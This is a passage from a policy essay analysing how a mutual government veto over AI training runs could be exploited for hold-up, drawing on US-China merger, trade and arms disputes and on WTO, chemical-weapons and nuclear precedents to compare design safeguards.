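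The competition concern was plausible, because Qualcomm was dominant in smartphone chips and NXP was strong in chips for other connected devices. But on 1 December, Trump and Xi had dinner in Buenos Aires, and according to a White House statement, Xi said he was open to approving the deal if it was "again presented to him". The statement also announced that Trump would hold off on a planned tariff increase. Qualcomm had not offered a new remedy in the meantime.

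If competition had been the only objection, a dinner about trade should not have changed anything. The wording also implies that the decision was Xi's, not the regulator's. However, this is the American account, and being open to a deal is not the same as approving it. Still, the trade dispute was very probably one reason for the silence in July, even if the regulator's concerns were sincere. In *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, the law firm McDermott advised clients that most mergers faced little extra risk, but that very large American mergers might face more, particularly if they raised real competition issues.

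Qualcomm replied to Xi's offer that the deadline had expired and that it considered the matter closed, according to Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Rules Out Renewed NXP Bid After China Opens Door* (2018). In the bargaining model, each week of delay slightly reduced the value of the training run, whereas the NXP deal lost all its value the night its deadline expired. China then lost whatever it might have obtained for approving the deal.

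When it dropped the purchase, Qualcomm (2018) announced that it would buy back up to $30 billion of its own shares. Carnegie's work on political hold-up predicts that fear of a foreign government will prevent some productive investments. Qualcomm's investment failed at the last step, after almost two years of preparation.

### Synopsys, caught between two governments

Synopsys, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in January 2024 to buy Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, for $35 billion. The companies sold too little in China to have to file for approval there, but in May 2024 SAMR required them to file anyway, according to MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys deal wins China approval after close scrutiny* (2025). By the summer of 2025, every other regulator had cleared the merger.

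On 29 May 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted Synopsys's sales to China. Two competitors, Cadence and Siemens, received similar orders, according to Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025). Synopsys now needed US permission to sell in China, in addition to the Chinese approval it needed to buy Ansys, a Pennsylvania company.

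The Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on 2 July 2025, as Synopsys (2025) announced that day. SAMR approved the Synopsys-Ansys merger twelve days later, one day before the companies' deadline, according to Reuters' *China gives conditional nod to Synopsys-Ansys deal, removing last major hurdle* (2025). Slaughter and May, however, note that the final date for completion was in January 2026.

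The timing of China's approval of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys suggests an exchange. In *China approves Synopsys-Ansys deal, signaling easing of US-China tensions* (2025), Trivium China read the approval as a sign of better relations. Investing.com reported in *China approves Synopsys' $35 bln Ansys acquisition* that Beijing had at first delayed the approval because of the trade war.

But SAMR also had a good legal reason to wait. One of its conditions required the merged company to keep supplying design software to Chinese customers on fair terms, and the behavioural conditions were to last at least ten years. Synopsys could hardly promise that while its own government forbade it to sell the software. The American restrictions were arguably the kind of new fact that allows SAMR to pause its review period. SAMR could therefore have followed its own rules and still withheld approval until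 Washington gave Beijing what it wanted.

SAMR also had a stronger competition case than it would have needed for a pretext. The two companies' combined share reached 70 to 75 percent in some markets, and the European Union and Britain required them to sell the same kinds of business as SAMR did.

Conditions give China's antitrust regulator some power even after it has approved a deal. In 2020 it let Nvidia buy the networking company Mellanox, and Nvidia promised in return to supply Chinese customers fairly. In December 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had broken that promise. American export controls limited what Nvidia could sell in China, so China could punish the company for obeying American rules. A compute veto could work the same way if approvals came with conditions. Beijing might approve an American training run on the condition that the developer share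 its safety results, then reopen the approval after Washington restricted what the developer could share.

Most American companies never face such trouble. Foster and Zhu (2025), in *China Is Clearing More Global Deals*, found that China still used a simplified procedure to quickly clear the vast majority of deals that raised no competition or industrial policy issues, including those with American buyers. This offers AI developers limited reassurance, because a frontier training run would resemble the Qualcomm and Synopsys deals much more than a routine merger.

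### Trading refusals in 2025

The Synopsys merger was a small part of a larger dispute, in which each government kept finding new approvals to withhold.

| 2025 | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April | Raised tariffs to 145 percent and stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip | Raised tariffs to 125 percent and required licences to export seven rare earths |
| May | Cut tariffs, then restricted chip-design software | Cut tariffs, but was slow to license rare earths |
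| June and July | Restored sales of the software and the H20 | Eased rare-earth exports and approved the Synopsys merger |
| September and October | Extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries | Extended rare-earth licensing to more metals and to some goods made abroad |
| November | Suspended the blacklist extension for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in car motors, missiles and wind turbines. It cited national security for the April licences, and the metals do have military uses. But the rules also covered civilian buyers, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets. This was close to hold-up in the original sense, because carmakers had built their factories around a Chinese part long before they needed Beijing's permission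 for each shipment.

The two governments cut their tariffs at talks in Geneva on 12 May. In late May Washington imposed the software restrictions that affected Synopsys. On 30 May Trump publicly accused China of violating the Geneva agreement, and American officials complained that China was still withholding rare-earth licences. In June officials met in London, where China promised to review export applications lawfully and the United States indicated it would lift some of its own measures.

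Those measures included one on AI. In April the Trump administration had stopped exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits, and it reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said openly that the H20 had been part of the deal over magnets. Washington had defended its chip controls as a security measure, so either the H20 was less dangerous than officials had suggested, or they accepted some danger to get the magnets. The American release of Huawei's phone equipment for Iraq in 2001 raised the same doubt.

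The autumn round of restrictions went faster. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its licensing system and claimed control over some foreign products containing even traces of Chinese metal. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Three weeks later he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and both governments suspended their newest measures for a year, though the April licensing rules stayed in place.

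In June 2025, Qualcomm completed a reduced version of its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli chip company, without notifying SAMR. SAMR opened an investigation on 10 October, the day after China announced new rare-earth controls. After Busan, the White House said that China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of the trade agreement, although Beijing had insisted in 2018 that antitrust had nothing to do with trade.

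### The truce in late 2026

The Busan truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended its side by only two months, to 10 January 2027, carrying out what Trump and Xi had agreed in Washington in September. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) lists what China continued to suspend:

- a 24 percent tariff on American goods;
- export controls on certain critical minerals and related technologies;
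- measures against 11 American companies on one blacklist and 16 on another;
- special port fees for ships linked to the United States;
- an investigation into shipping and shipbuilding supply chains;
- sanctions on five American-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen ten days later but announced no further extension. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The leaders had also not finalised a $60 billion package of tariff cuts proposed in September. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the two sides might want to start there to build trust.

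The truce expires unless both sides agree to renew it. Its term has shrunk from twelve months to two, much as the authorisation for aid to Syria was shortened to six months. The next renewal could cause a dispute, because American courts struck down some of Trump's tariffs and China said it would adjust its own measures if the United States replaced those tariffs under another law.

### Nvidia's chips need two permissions

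After Busan, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20. The Commerce Department eased its licensing policy in January 2026. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the arrangement put a 25 percent tariff on those that passed through the United States on the way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Washington was in effect charging for its consent. A tariff does not make a chip safer, so the arrangement makes sense only if officials already considered the H200 an acceptable risk, or thought the money and goodwill justified the risk.

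Between December 2025 and May 2026, the department approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to records released by a House committee. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped".

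Beijing was now the one withholding approval, restricting imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why.

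The idle chips in Hong Kong resemble the idle data centre in the opening example, but Beijing has not publicly demanded anything for letting them in. It is mainly denying them to its own companies, which need more computing power. Beijing's refusal also means that Washington cannot get much in return for granting an export licence.

The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. The rule also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect immediately, on the day Trump left for Asia. Neither government has announced a deal to trade the rule for something in Shenzhen,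 if Washington intended one.

### The arms package for Taiwan

Arms for Taiwan have been part of the bargaining between the United States and China since at least May 2026, when Trump said of the $14 billion package, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China." Associated Press' *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) reported that he did not say what he wanted in return, though he was already asking China to import more from the United States and to use its influence with Iran. Neither government is publicly known to have offered AI chips in exchange for a decision on the arms.

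China is also believed to have used Xi's visit to Washington as leverage, warning in September that it would cancel the visit if the United States approved the package, according to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026). The article also cites reports that Trump wanted to postpone the sale until 2028 or 2029. Manoj Joshi, of the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, said in the article that Trump might use the package to extract concessions, but that China could also use the situation to delay it further.

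The visit went ahead and the package stayed on hold. *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley, 2026) reports that David Perdue, the American ambassador to China, said Trump had described arms sales to Taiwan as routine and had asked whether Xi would like to buy American weapons too. Analysts quoted in *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) thought Washington might keep delaying the sale because Trump and Xi were to meet twice more that year.

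In 2024 China broke off arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, but the Biden administration approved more sales anyway. The threat to cancel a summit may have worked better because Trump wanted the meeting, although the official explanation, a need for munitions, could also account for the delay in arms sales. If the threat did matter, Beijing influenced an arms sale by putting a visit at risk. Threatening to keep a finished data centre idle by withholding a signature would be much stronger leverage.

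### Restraint, or more ways to refuse

Mutual dependence may have restrained both governments in these years. Tariffs above 100 percent lasted about a month in 2025. The April round took about three months to settle and the October round three weeks. Neither side has returned to full confrontation, and the chip rule of November 2026 did not stop Xi from meeting Trump at the airport two days later. This is roughly what one would expect from a reciprocal veto when both sides have a similar amount to lose.

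The other reading is that each round led both governments to acquire more ways to refuse. Most of the measures on China's November list are suspended and could return in January. In a Chinese-language briefing of February 2026, Slaughter and May also found a marked increase in the risk that SAMR would demand filings for smaller deals in sensitive fields, and judged that cross-border deals involving China had become less predictable. In Washington, senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, which would give a second American body the power to block them.

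The second reading fits the longer record better. Dependence shortened each dispute but did not prevent the next one. China expanded its rare-earth controls in October 2025, after the April controls had helped it regain access to the software and the H20. Gaining something by withholding approval gives a government good reason to look for other approvals it can withhold.

An AI developer could lose its lead in a dispute lasting only three months. If the United States and China had held a veto over each other's AI training in 2025, either government could have withheld approval for training runs as well as exports of magnets or software.

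### Learning to do without the other

Both governments also spent money to limit the effect of the other's refusals. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. American taxpayers may pay well above the market price for metals that China sells more cheaply.

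China is giving up computing power to become independent of American chips. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have helped Chinese developers immediately, while domestic replacements will take time. American restrictions had already pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic suppliers. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, complained in May 2025 that the restrictions had halved the company's share of the Chinese market.

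These investments improve each side's outside option. Their main drawback for rare earths is cost. The equivalent investment under a compute veto would be in chips and data centres that could run without the rival's approval, and each one would also weaken the veto's restraint on AI.

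## Design features that could limit hold-up over AI training

Governments could guard against hold-up by limiting how the keyholder uses its veto, rather than by building chips and data centres outside an agreement. Most such limits would also somewhat weaken the restraint on AI training, because a rule that blocks refusals made for bad reasons can also block justified ones.

The earlier bargaining example helps to compare these design features. State A wants to start a training run worth 100 to A that would leave its rival B worse off by 20. If B alone can block the run and nothing limits its veto, B can extract a concession worth 60.

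### Deadlines and default approval

If silence counts as approval after a deadline, a keyholder has to object openly to stop a training run. But a keyholder that can pause the review period, as China's merger regulator can, could hold up the run without objecting, so someone else would have to control the power to pause.

Governments could go further and require more than one objection to block a training run. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* contains such a rule for challenge inspections, in which one member country demands a visit to any site in another. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request. At least three-quarters of all its members must vote against the inspection because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

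Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If both have seats on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object to stop the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine of them did not object. The Council can also consider making a country that abuses the procedure pay towards the inspection.

Nobody knows how well this would work, because as of July 2025 no country had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW, which carries out the convention, has instead investigated chemical weapons through improvised missions, in Syria and elsewhere. The update also suggests that a country could obstruct an inspection the Council had let through, for example by leaving inspectors waiting for visas. Of the 193 members, 51 had not named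 the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 20 had not supplied usable information about visas.

Under the chemical weapons convention, inspections go ahead if governments cannot agree, so the default favours scrutiny. Approving AI training by default would favour the activity under suspicion, because the developer could train the model without governments agreeing. The convention's rule would therefore be safer to copy for inspections of data centres than for approvals of training runs. Using it for inspections would also prevent one kind of hold-up, because a government could not demand a concession for letting inspectors in.

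Copying this voting rule for training runs would let a dangerous run go ahead even if most governments wanted to stop it. The rule would not work in an agreement between only the United States and China, because excluding the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote.

### How the veto moved at the WTO

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* has an even stronger default. A panel's ruling on a trade dispute stands unless a party appeals or every member present, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. Before these rules took effect in 1995, the losing country could block a ruling, and often did.

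But the WTO's members still appoint the seven judges of its Appellate Body by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States has done so since 2017. As the judges' terms ended, their number fell to one by December 2019, too few to hear an appeal, which requires three. The last judge left a year later, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, an account by Japan's trade ministry (METI).

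A WTO ruling cannot take effect until any appeal is over. Because the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, a government that loses can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. The United States did this in February 2026 with a ruling on its own tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). On 24 November, the United States blocked a proposal to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 102nd time. The proposal had the support of 132 members (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*).

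Washington complains that the judges created obligations that governments had never accepted, and it has listed 56 examples. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative likewise objects that dispute settlement was never meant to make new rules. Washington is not publicly demanding anything unrelated to the court, but a government with such a demand could use the same power over appointments.

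The WTO's first-level panels have survived because their rules leave less to consensus. If the two sides cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. A government can also delay the creation of a panel only once. The United States objected to a Brazilian request at the November meeting, but if Brazil asks again at the next meeting, it will get its panel unless every member present agrees not to create one.

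A rule that approves AI training by default after a deadline would need to protect whatever an approval depends on, including the staff who receive requests, their budget and the software that unlocks the chips. MIRI's draft treaty requires Washington and Beijing to agree on both the budget and the head of the technical body. By withholding consent, either government could leave nobody in office to enforce a deadline.

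### Safety grounds and expert review

An agreement could also list the safety grounds on which a keyholder may refuse, and let experts overrule a refusal that those grounds do not justify. The keyholder might have to show, for example, that the developer could lose control of the model or that someone could easily steal it. "National security" would be a poor ground, because it could cover almost any foreign-policy dispute.

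The bargaining model shows how much review could help. Suppose B has no real safety concern, but the experts would still uphold its objection with probability *q*. Without a deal, A now gets 100 × (1 − *q*) on average and B gets −20 × (1 − *q*). The concession is then

½ × [100*q* + 20*q*] = 60*q*.

If the experts upheld three in ten such objections, the concession would fall from 60 to 18. This leaves out the losses from waiting for them to decide.

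The most effective pretexts rest on real facts, as China's stated case against the peacekeepers in Macedonia did. Every frontier model will have some untested abilities and some weak evidence about its developer's control, so even honest experts may uphold a large share of objections. They can judge whether a concern is reasonable, but they cannot tell why a government raised it.

Past conduct would give the experts better evidence. If Beijing objected to an American run because it lacked a certain test, they could check whether Beijing had required that test of Chinese developers or of earlier American runs. This would require good records of both countries' runs. But a patient government could prepare its pretext by asking for the test every time, long before it wanted anything in return for dropping the request.

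Some of the WTO's rules for dispute panels could help keep reviewers independent. Citizens of the disputing countries cannot serve on a panel unless both sides agree. Governments may not instruct panellists, and neither side may discuss the case with them privately. The citizenship rule would be harder to follow for AI, since many of the people who understand frontier training are American or Chinese. The panels' schedule would be far too slow, because a case can take nine months, or twelve with an appeal.

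Expert review is harder when the evidence is secret. Suppose Beijing says a spy has learned that the developer has disabled a safety system. Showing the evidence might expose the spy, but without it the experts have nothing to assess. A proper review might also require the developer to show its code to people it suspects of working for a competitor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country shield sensitive installations and data that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, and a WTO panel may not reveal confidential information without permission. Neither rule helps when a government will not show its evidence even to the reviewers.

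If the experts accept secret claims, *q* rises to 1 and the full veto returns. If the experts reject such claims, a run may start even though the warning was correct. As a compromise, a secret claim could trigger a single pause of perhaps ten days while inspectors look for their own evidence. A government could still use those ten days as leverage, but it could not keep a data centre idle for a year.

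Rules against linkage would add little by themselves. Under WTO rules, complaints about distinct matters "should not be linked", but there is no penalty for linking them. The WTO's rules on retaliation are more useful. A country that wins a case may suspend trade benefits if the loser does not comply. It should start in the same sector as the violation, and the harm it causes must be equivalent to the harm it suffered, which arbitrators can check.

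An AI agreement could similarly let Washington delay a Chinese training run of equal value if the experts rejected a Chinese objection that had delayed an American run by several weeks. That would keep the dispute within AI and give Beijing a reason not to object lightly. But it would also delay a second run for reasons unrelated to its safety, and it would not deter Beijing if China had no run waiting.

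### Approving whole classes of runs in advance

A keyholder has less opportunity for hold-up if no one needs its approval for each training run. Nuclear agreements provide a precedent. Countries that buy American nuclear fuel or technology generally need US consent to reprocess the spent fuel, because reprocessing extracts plutonium that can be used in reactors or weapons.

In 1977 Japan had just built a reprocessing plant at Tokai and needed American agreement to run it. President Jimmy Carter had turned against reprocessing because of the risk of nuclear proliferation. After months of talks, the United States let the plant process up to 99 tonnes of spent fuel over two years. Japan was in the same position as a developer that has built a data centre and needs a rival's consent to train AI there, though the Americans were bargaining over proliferation, the issue their consent was meant to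 address.

The US-Japan nuclear agreement that took effect in July 1988 replaced this uncertainty with advance consent for listed facilities. Its initial thirty-year term ended in 2018, and it has remained in force since, though either country can end it with six months' notice. Washington can suspend its consent in exceptional cases, to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. The two governments fought over cars and computer chips in the years that followed, but American negotiators had no routine reprocessing requests to leave unanswered.

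South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States did not give such broad consent. It included no general permission to reprocess, and it made enriching uranium depend on further consultation and written agreement. South Korea has long wanted the same freedom as Japan. In a joint fact sheet published with South Korea in November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing there. The fact sheet also covered lower American tariffs on South Korean cars, American support for South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, and South Korea's promise to invest $350 billion in the United States.

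The package does not prove that Seoul offered investment in exchange for nuclear consent. The fact sheet made that consent subject to the existing agreement and American law, so South Korea had gained support for a process rather than permission. But because Washington had not yet consented, the issue could still be included in a trade package in 2025, whereas Japan had settled it for its listed facilities in 1988.

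Two governments could approve in advance any training run that stays below a certain size, takes place in a listed data centre, and uses agreed training methods and safety tests. A developer could then start a run once it had reported it. Either government could still seek leverage by claiming that a run fell outside the approved class, suspending its consent on security grounds, or threatening to end the agreement. But ending the agreement would affect every run in the class, including that government's own, so the threat would be a poorly targeted way to influence an unrelated dispute, such as one over an arms sale.

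However, a class of training runs can become more dangerous after governments approve it. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data rapidly increase what a model can do with a given amount of training. A size limit that looks cautious when governments sign could allow very capable models a few years later. The Japanese precedent has a similar problem. Japan extracted plutonium faster than its reactors could use it and now owns about 45 tonnes, most of it stored in Britain and France.

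Advance consent for classes of runs also works least well for the largest runs. A frontier run may produce a model more capable than any before it, so governments have no experience on which to base that consent. They could approve modest steps, such as any run with up to twice the compute of a model that both governments had already found safe. A developer planning a tenfold increase would still have to ask for approval, and a rival could demand the most for a run like that.

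Aarne and Petrie describe a more permanent version, a "ratchet" under which the rules on chips can only become more permissive. Governments would begin with a strict limit on large computations and add exceptions as they learned which were safe. A keyholder could not revoke an exception, so each one it granted would reduce its leverage. But a mistaken exception would also be permanent, and Aarne and Petrie think that in many cases governments would need the power to add restrictions when new dangers appeared.

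### One approval or several checkpoints

An agreement could require approval only before a training run starts, or also at several points during it. Later checks are valuable for safety because the first approval is based on a plan, and developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do. Some dangerous abilities may appear only late in training.

One problem with checkpoints is that each comes after the developer has spent more. Suppose developer A has a finished data centre but must spend another 30 on electricity and chip time to complete the run. If rival B can veto the run only at the start, A can still save that 30 by walking away.

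| When B decides | What A gains from approval | Concession | What A keeps after the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Just before it ends | 100 | 60 | 10 |

At the late checkpoint, the 30 is gone whether or not B approves. A would rather concede 60 than abandon a nearly complete model.

More checkpoints also give the keyholder more chances to use its veto as leverage in an unrelated dispute. If there is a 10 percent chance at each checkpoint that the keyholder has a grievance it is ready to press, and these chances are independent, a run with four checkpoints has a 34 percent chance of facing at least one such grievance.

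Governments could agree beforehand on the tests and on which results would stop training, instead of voting at each check. Inspectors would test the model on schedule, and training would continue unless one of those results occurred. A government seeking leverage could still tell its inspectors to dispute the results or stay away, so the agreement would need substitutes who could do the tests without them.

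This gives up the chance to react to something alarming that no test measures. Letting the inspectors jointly order one short pause after an unexpected result would partly fix this. If one country's inspectors could order the pause alone, that country could again use each checkpoint for hold-up.

### Signatures that stop everyone

In Buterin's scheme, the same weekly signatures keep all industrial AI hardware running, so a body that refuses to sign stops every country's chips. *d/acc* also suggests that the chips could require proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. That would prevent a body from secretly sending its signature to a favoured country.

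The protection depends on how much the refuser would lose. Suppose a shutdown would cost A 100 over some period.

| B's position during a shutdown | What B loses | Concession by A |
|---|---|---|
| B uses little AI | 30 | 35 |
| B also has unlocked chips for most of its needs | 10 | 45 |
| B's unlocked chips let it overtake A | −20 (a gain) | 60 |

If B depended on AI as much as A did, it would also lose 100 and could extract nothing. In the last row, B regains its original leverage, even though the shutdown formally applies to everyone equally.

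Finding unlocked chips would therefore be essential. Aarne and Petrie suggest having testers take apart a random sample of new chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped *n* tampered chips into production, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is 63 percent for a thousand chips and nearly 100 percent for ten thousand. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands. A state that wanted unlocked chips would do better to make them in a secret factory, keep old ones that never had locks, or find a software flaw that unlocked many devices at once.

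All-or-nothing signatures also can't target a single training run. A government worried about one reckless run in Texas could stop it only by shutting down data centres around the world, so it would probably hesitate until the danger was extreme. The feature is therefore suitable as an emergency brake but nearly useless for deciding which runs may start.

### What a third keyholder changes

Governments could also let a majority of keyholders approve a training run. If there are only two keyholders, a majority requires both, so each can still veto a run. The table shows who could block an American run that Washington supports.

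| Keyholders | Signatures needed | Who can block the run |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | One | Nobody |
| United States and China | Both | China |
| United States, China and a third | Two | China and the third together |
| United States, China and a third | All three | China or the third alone |

Requiring only one signature to approve a training run restrains nobody, because each government can approve its own developers. Adding a third keyholder allows a middle option between that and a full veto, in which any two of the three must sign. Washington would then need either Beijing or the third keyholder to agree, and could turn to one if the other made an unreasonable demand.

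Competition between Beijing and the third keyholder could greatly reduce the concessions either could demand from Washington. If Beijing expects the third keyholder to sign, it would have reason to accept even a small concession, because refusing would not stop the training run. The third keyholder would reason in the same way about Beijing. Washington had a similar advantage with the temporary members of the UN Security Council, because it could replace one member's vote with another's.

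But Beijing and the third keyholder could agree to refuse together. If the run did not harm the third keyholder, the pair could extract the original 60 and share it. They could also approve each other's runs while refusing every American one. Washington could do the same to Beijing if the third keyholder were a US ally. With the European Union as the third keyholder, Beijing would probably expect to lose most close decisions and would have little reason to join.

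Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could hold the third key collectively, which would also give them a reason to join. These states would need a rule for deciding when to sign. If they required unanimity, a single small country could hold up a training run, or a great power could pay it to do so. If they used majority voting, the great powers would compete for votes.

Majority approval lets a training run go ahead even when the outvoted government is right to object. If Beijing had good evidence that an American developer was losing control of its model, Washington and the third keyholder could still approve the run because they trusted the developer or had a commercial interest in the model.

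Different decisions could require different numbers of signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence to keep existing chips running could need a signature from only one of several major states, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused. A new frontier training run could still need two signatures out of three. Hospitals and banks could then keep using their chips during a dispute between two governments, while frontier training would still need outside approval.

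If one signature can extend old rules, a government could also secretly keep them after agreeing to stricter ones. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose keeping each government's signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and would not sign two conflicting sets of rules. The details need more research, and a government could still openly refuse the stricter rules and extend the old ones indefinitely.

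If a fallback ruleset kept existing models running, a keyholder could threaten frontier research but not the electricity grid or hospitals. The keyholder might get around this limit by refusing to approve newer models that those services had come to depend on. If the existing models could do AI research, the rules would also have to block that use without interrupting the models' ordinary work.

### The features compared

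| Feature | Hold-up it limits | How a determined keyholder gets round it | Restraint it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision deadline with default approval | Silent delay | Objects openly, pauses the clock or blocks appointments | A dangerous run starts if reviewers miss the deadline |
| Listed grounds with expert review | Refusal with no safety reason | Finds a true but minor concern, or cites secret evidence | Dangers that are not on the list or that nobody can prove |
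| Advance approval of classes | Demands over each routine run | Disputes whether a run qualifies, or suspends consent | Approved classes become more dangerous as methods improve |
| One approval instead of several | Demands after the developer has spent more | Makes its demand before the run starts | Governments cannot react to what training reveals |
| All-or-nothing signatures | Refusals aimed at one country | Relies less on AI or keeps unlocked chips | Governments cannot stop one run without stopping them all |
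| Two signatures out of three | A veto by one rival | Recruits the third keyholder | The majority can approve a run that the minority rightly fears |
| Fallback rules | Threats to shut down ordinary AI services | Withholds approval for newer models and frontier runs | Existing systems keep running, including any that prove dangerous |

### One request through a combined design

Suppose the United States and China combine several of these features. Washington, Beijing and a review panel each hold a signing key, and the chips start a large training run when they receive two of the three signatures. The panel must sign on day 30 unless an objection is pending or it has upheld one, and its processor does this automatically.

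The panel has seven experts. Each government appoints two, and those four choose the other three. If they cannot agree within 20 days, an outside official chooses the three, as the WTO's Director-General does for trade panels. Experts stay in office until their successors take office, and four votes decide a case even if some members stay away.

Objections must cite a listed safety ground and arrive by day 14, unless they are based on new evidence. A government that will not show its evidence can delay a run once, for up to ten days. An American company now asks to start a 90-day run too large for any pre-approved class.

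| Day | What happens | What the rules do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company files its training plan, safety tests and security arrangements. | The 30 days begin. |
| 3 | The panel's staff confirm that the file is complete. | Neither government can claim later that the clock never started. |
| 11 | Beijing objects that the company will test for dangerous hacking abilities only at the end of training. | The objection is on time and cites a listed ground. |
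| 17 | Five of the seven experts uphold it, including one American appointee. | The panel cannot sign until the company fixes the problem. |
| 21 | The company adds tests on the 30th and 60th days of training, with results that would stop the run. | The experts check the new plan. |
| 23 | The experts accept it. | The original deadline of day 30 still applies. |
| 26 | At trade talks, a Chinese official says that approval would be easier if Washington cancelled an arms package for Taiwan. | No rule applies, because nobody has filed anything. |
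| 28 | Beijing objects that the company plans to remove the model's safety controls for Taiwan's armed forces. It says the evidence is new and secret. | The ten-day pause begins. |
| 33 | Inspectors find that a Taiwanese ministry uses one of the company's older models, but nothing about the new one. | They report to the panel. |
| 36 | The panel asks Beijing to show its evidence to two experts in private. Beijing declines. | The pause continues but cannot start again. |
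| 38 | Five experts reject the objection. | The panel signs. With Washington's signature, the run starts. |

The first objection worked as the veto's supporters would want. Beijing had a real concern, the company dealt with it, and the run became safer without missing the deadline. The objection did not give Beijing another vote during training, because the run would continue or stop based on test results.

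The second objection was a demand about Taiwan presented as a safety concern, and it delayed the run by eight days. If a week of delay takes 5 off the value of a run worth 100, the eight days lowered the run's value to Washington by about 6. In the bargaining model, Washington would concede only about 3 to avoid that delay, far too little to justify cancelling an arms package.

Washington could not be sure of winning, though, because the Taiwanese ministry gave the accusation some plausibility. If Washington thought on day 28 that the panel had a 30 percent chance of upholding the objection, the concession would rise to about 20. That might be enough to postpone the package for a few months, especially if the president already saw it as a bargaining chip.

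Beijing could also respond after day 38 by withholding its inspectors, obstructing the next update to the rules or arguing that the panel had exceeded its powers. The combined design lets the run start despite Beijing's objection, but it doesn't prevent Beijing from leaving the agreement.

The accusation might also have been true. Beijing may have declined to show its evidence because doing so would have sent a source inside the company to prison. In that case, the rules that prevented hold-up also let the company train a model whose safety controls it intended to remove, and tests during training might not have revealed the plan.

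Both governments would have to accept that risk before they knew which side of a dispute they would be on. If American intelligence agencies had a secret warning about a Chinese training run and would not share it with the panel, Washington would get the same ten days.
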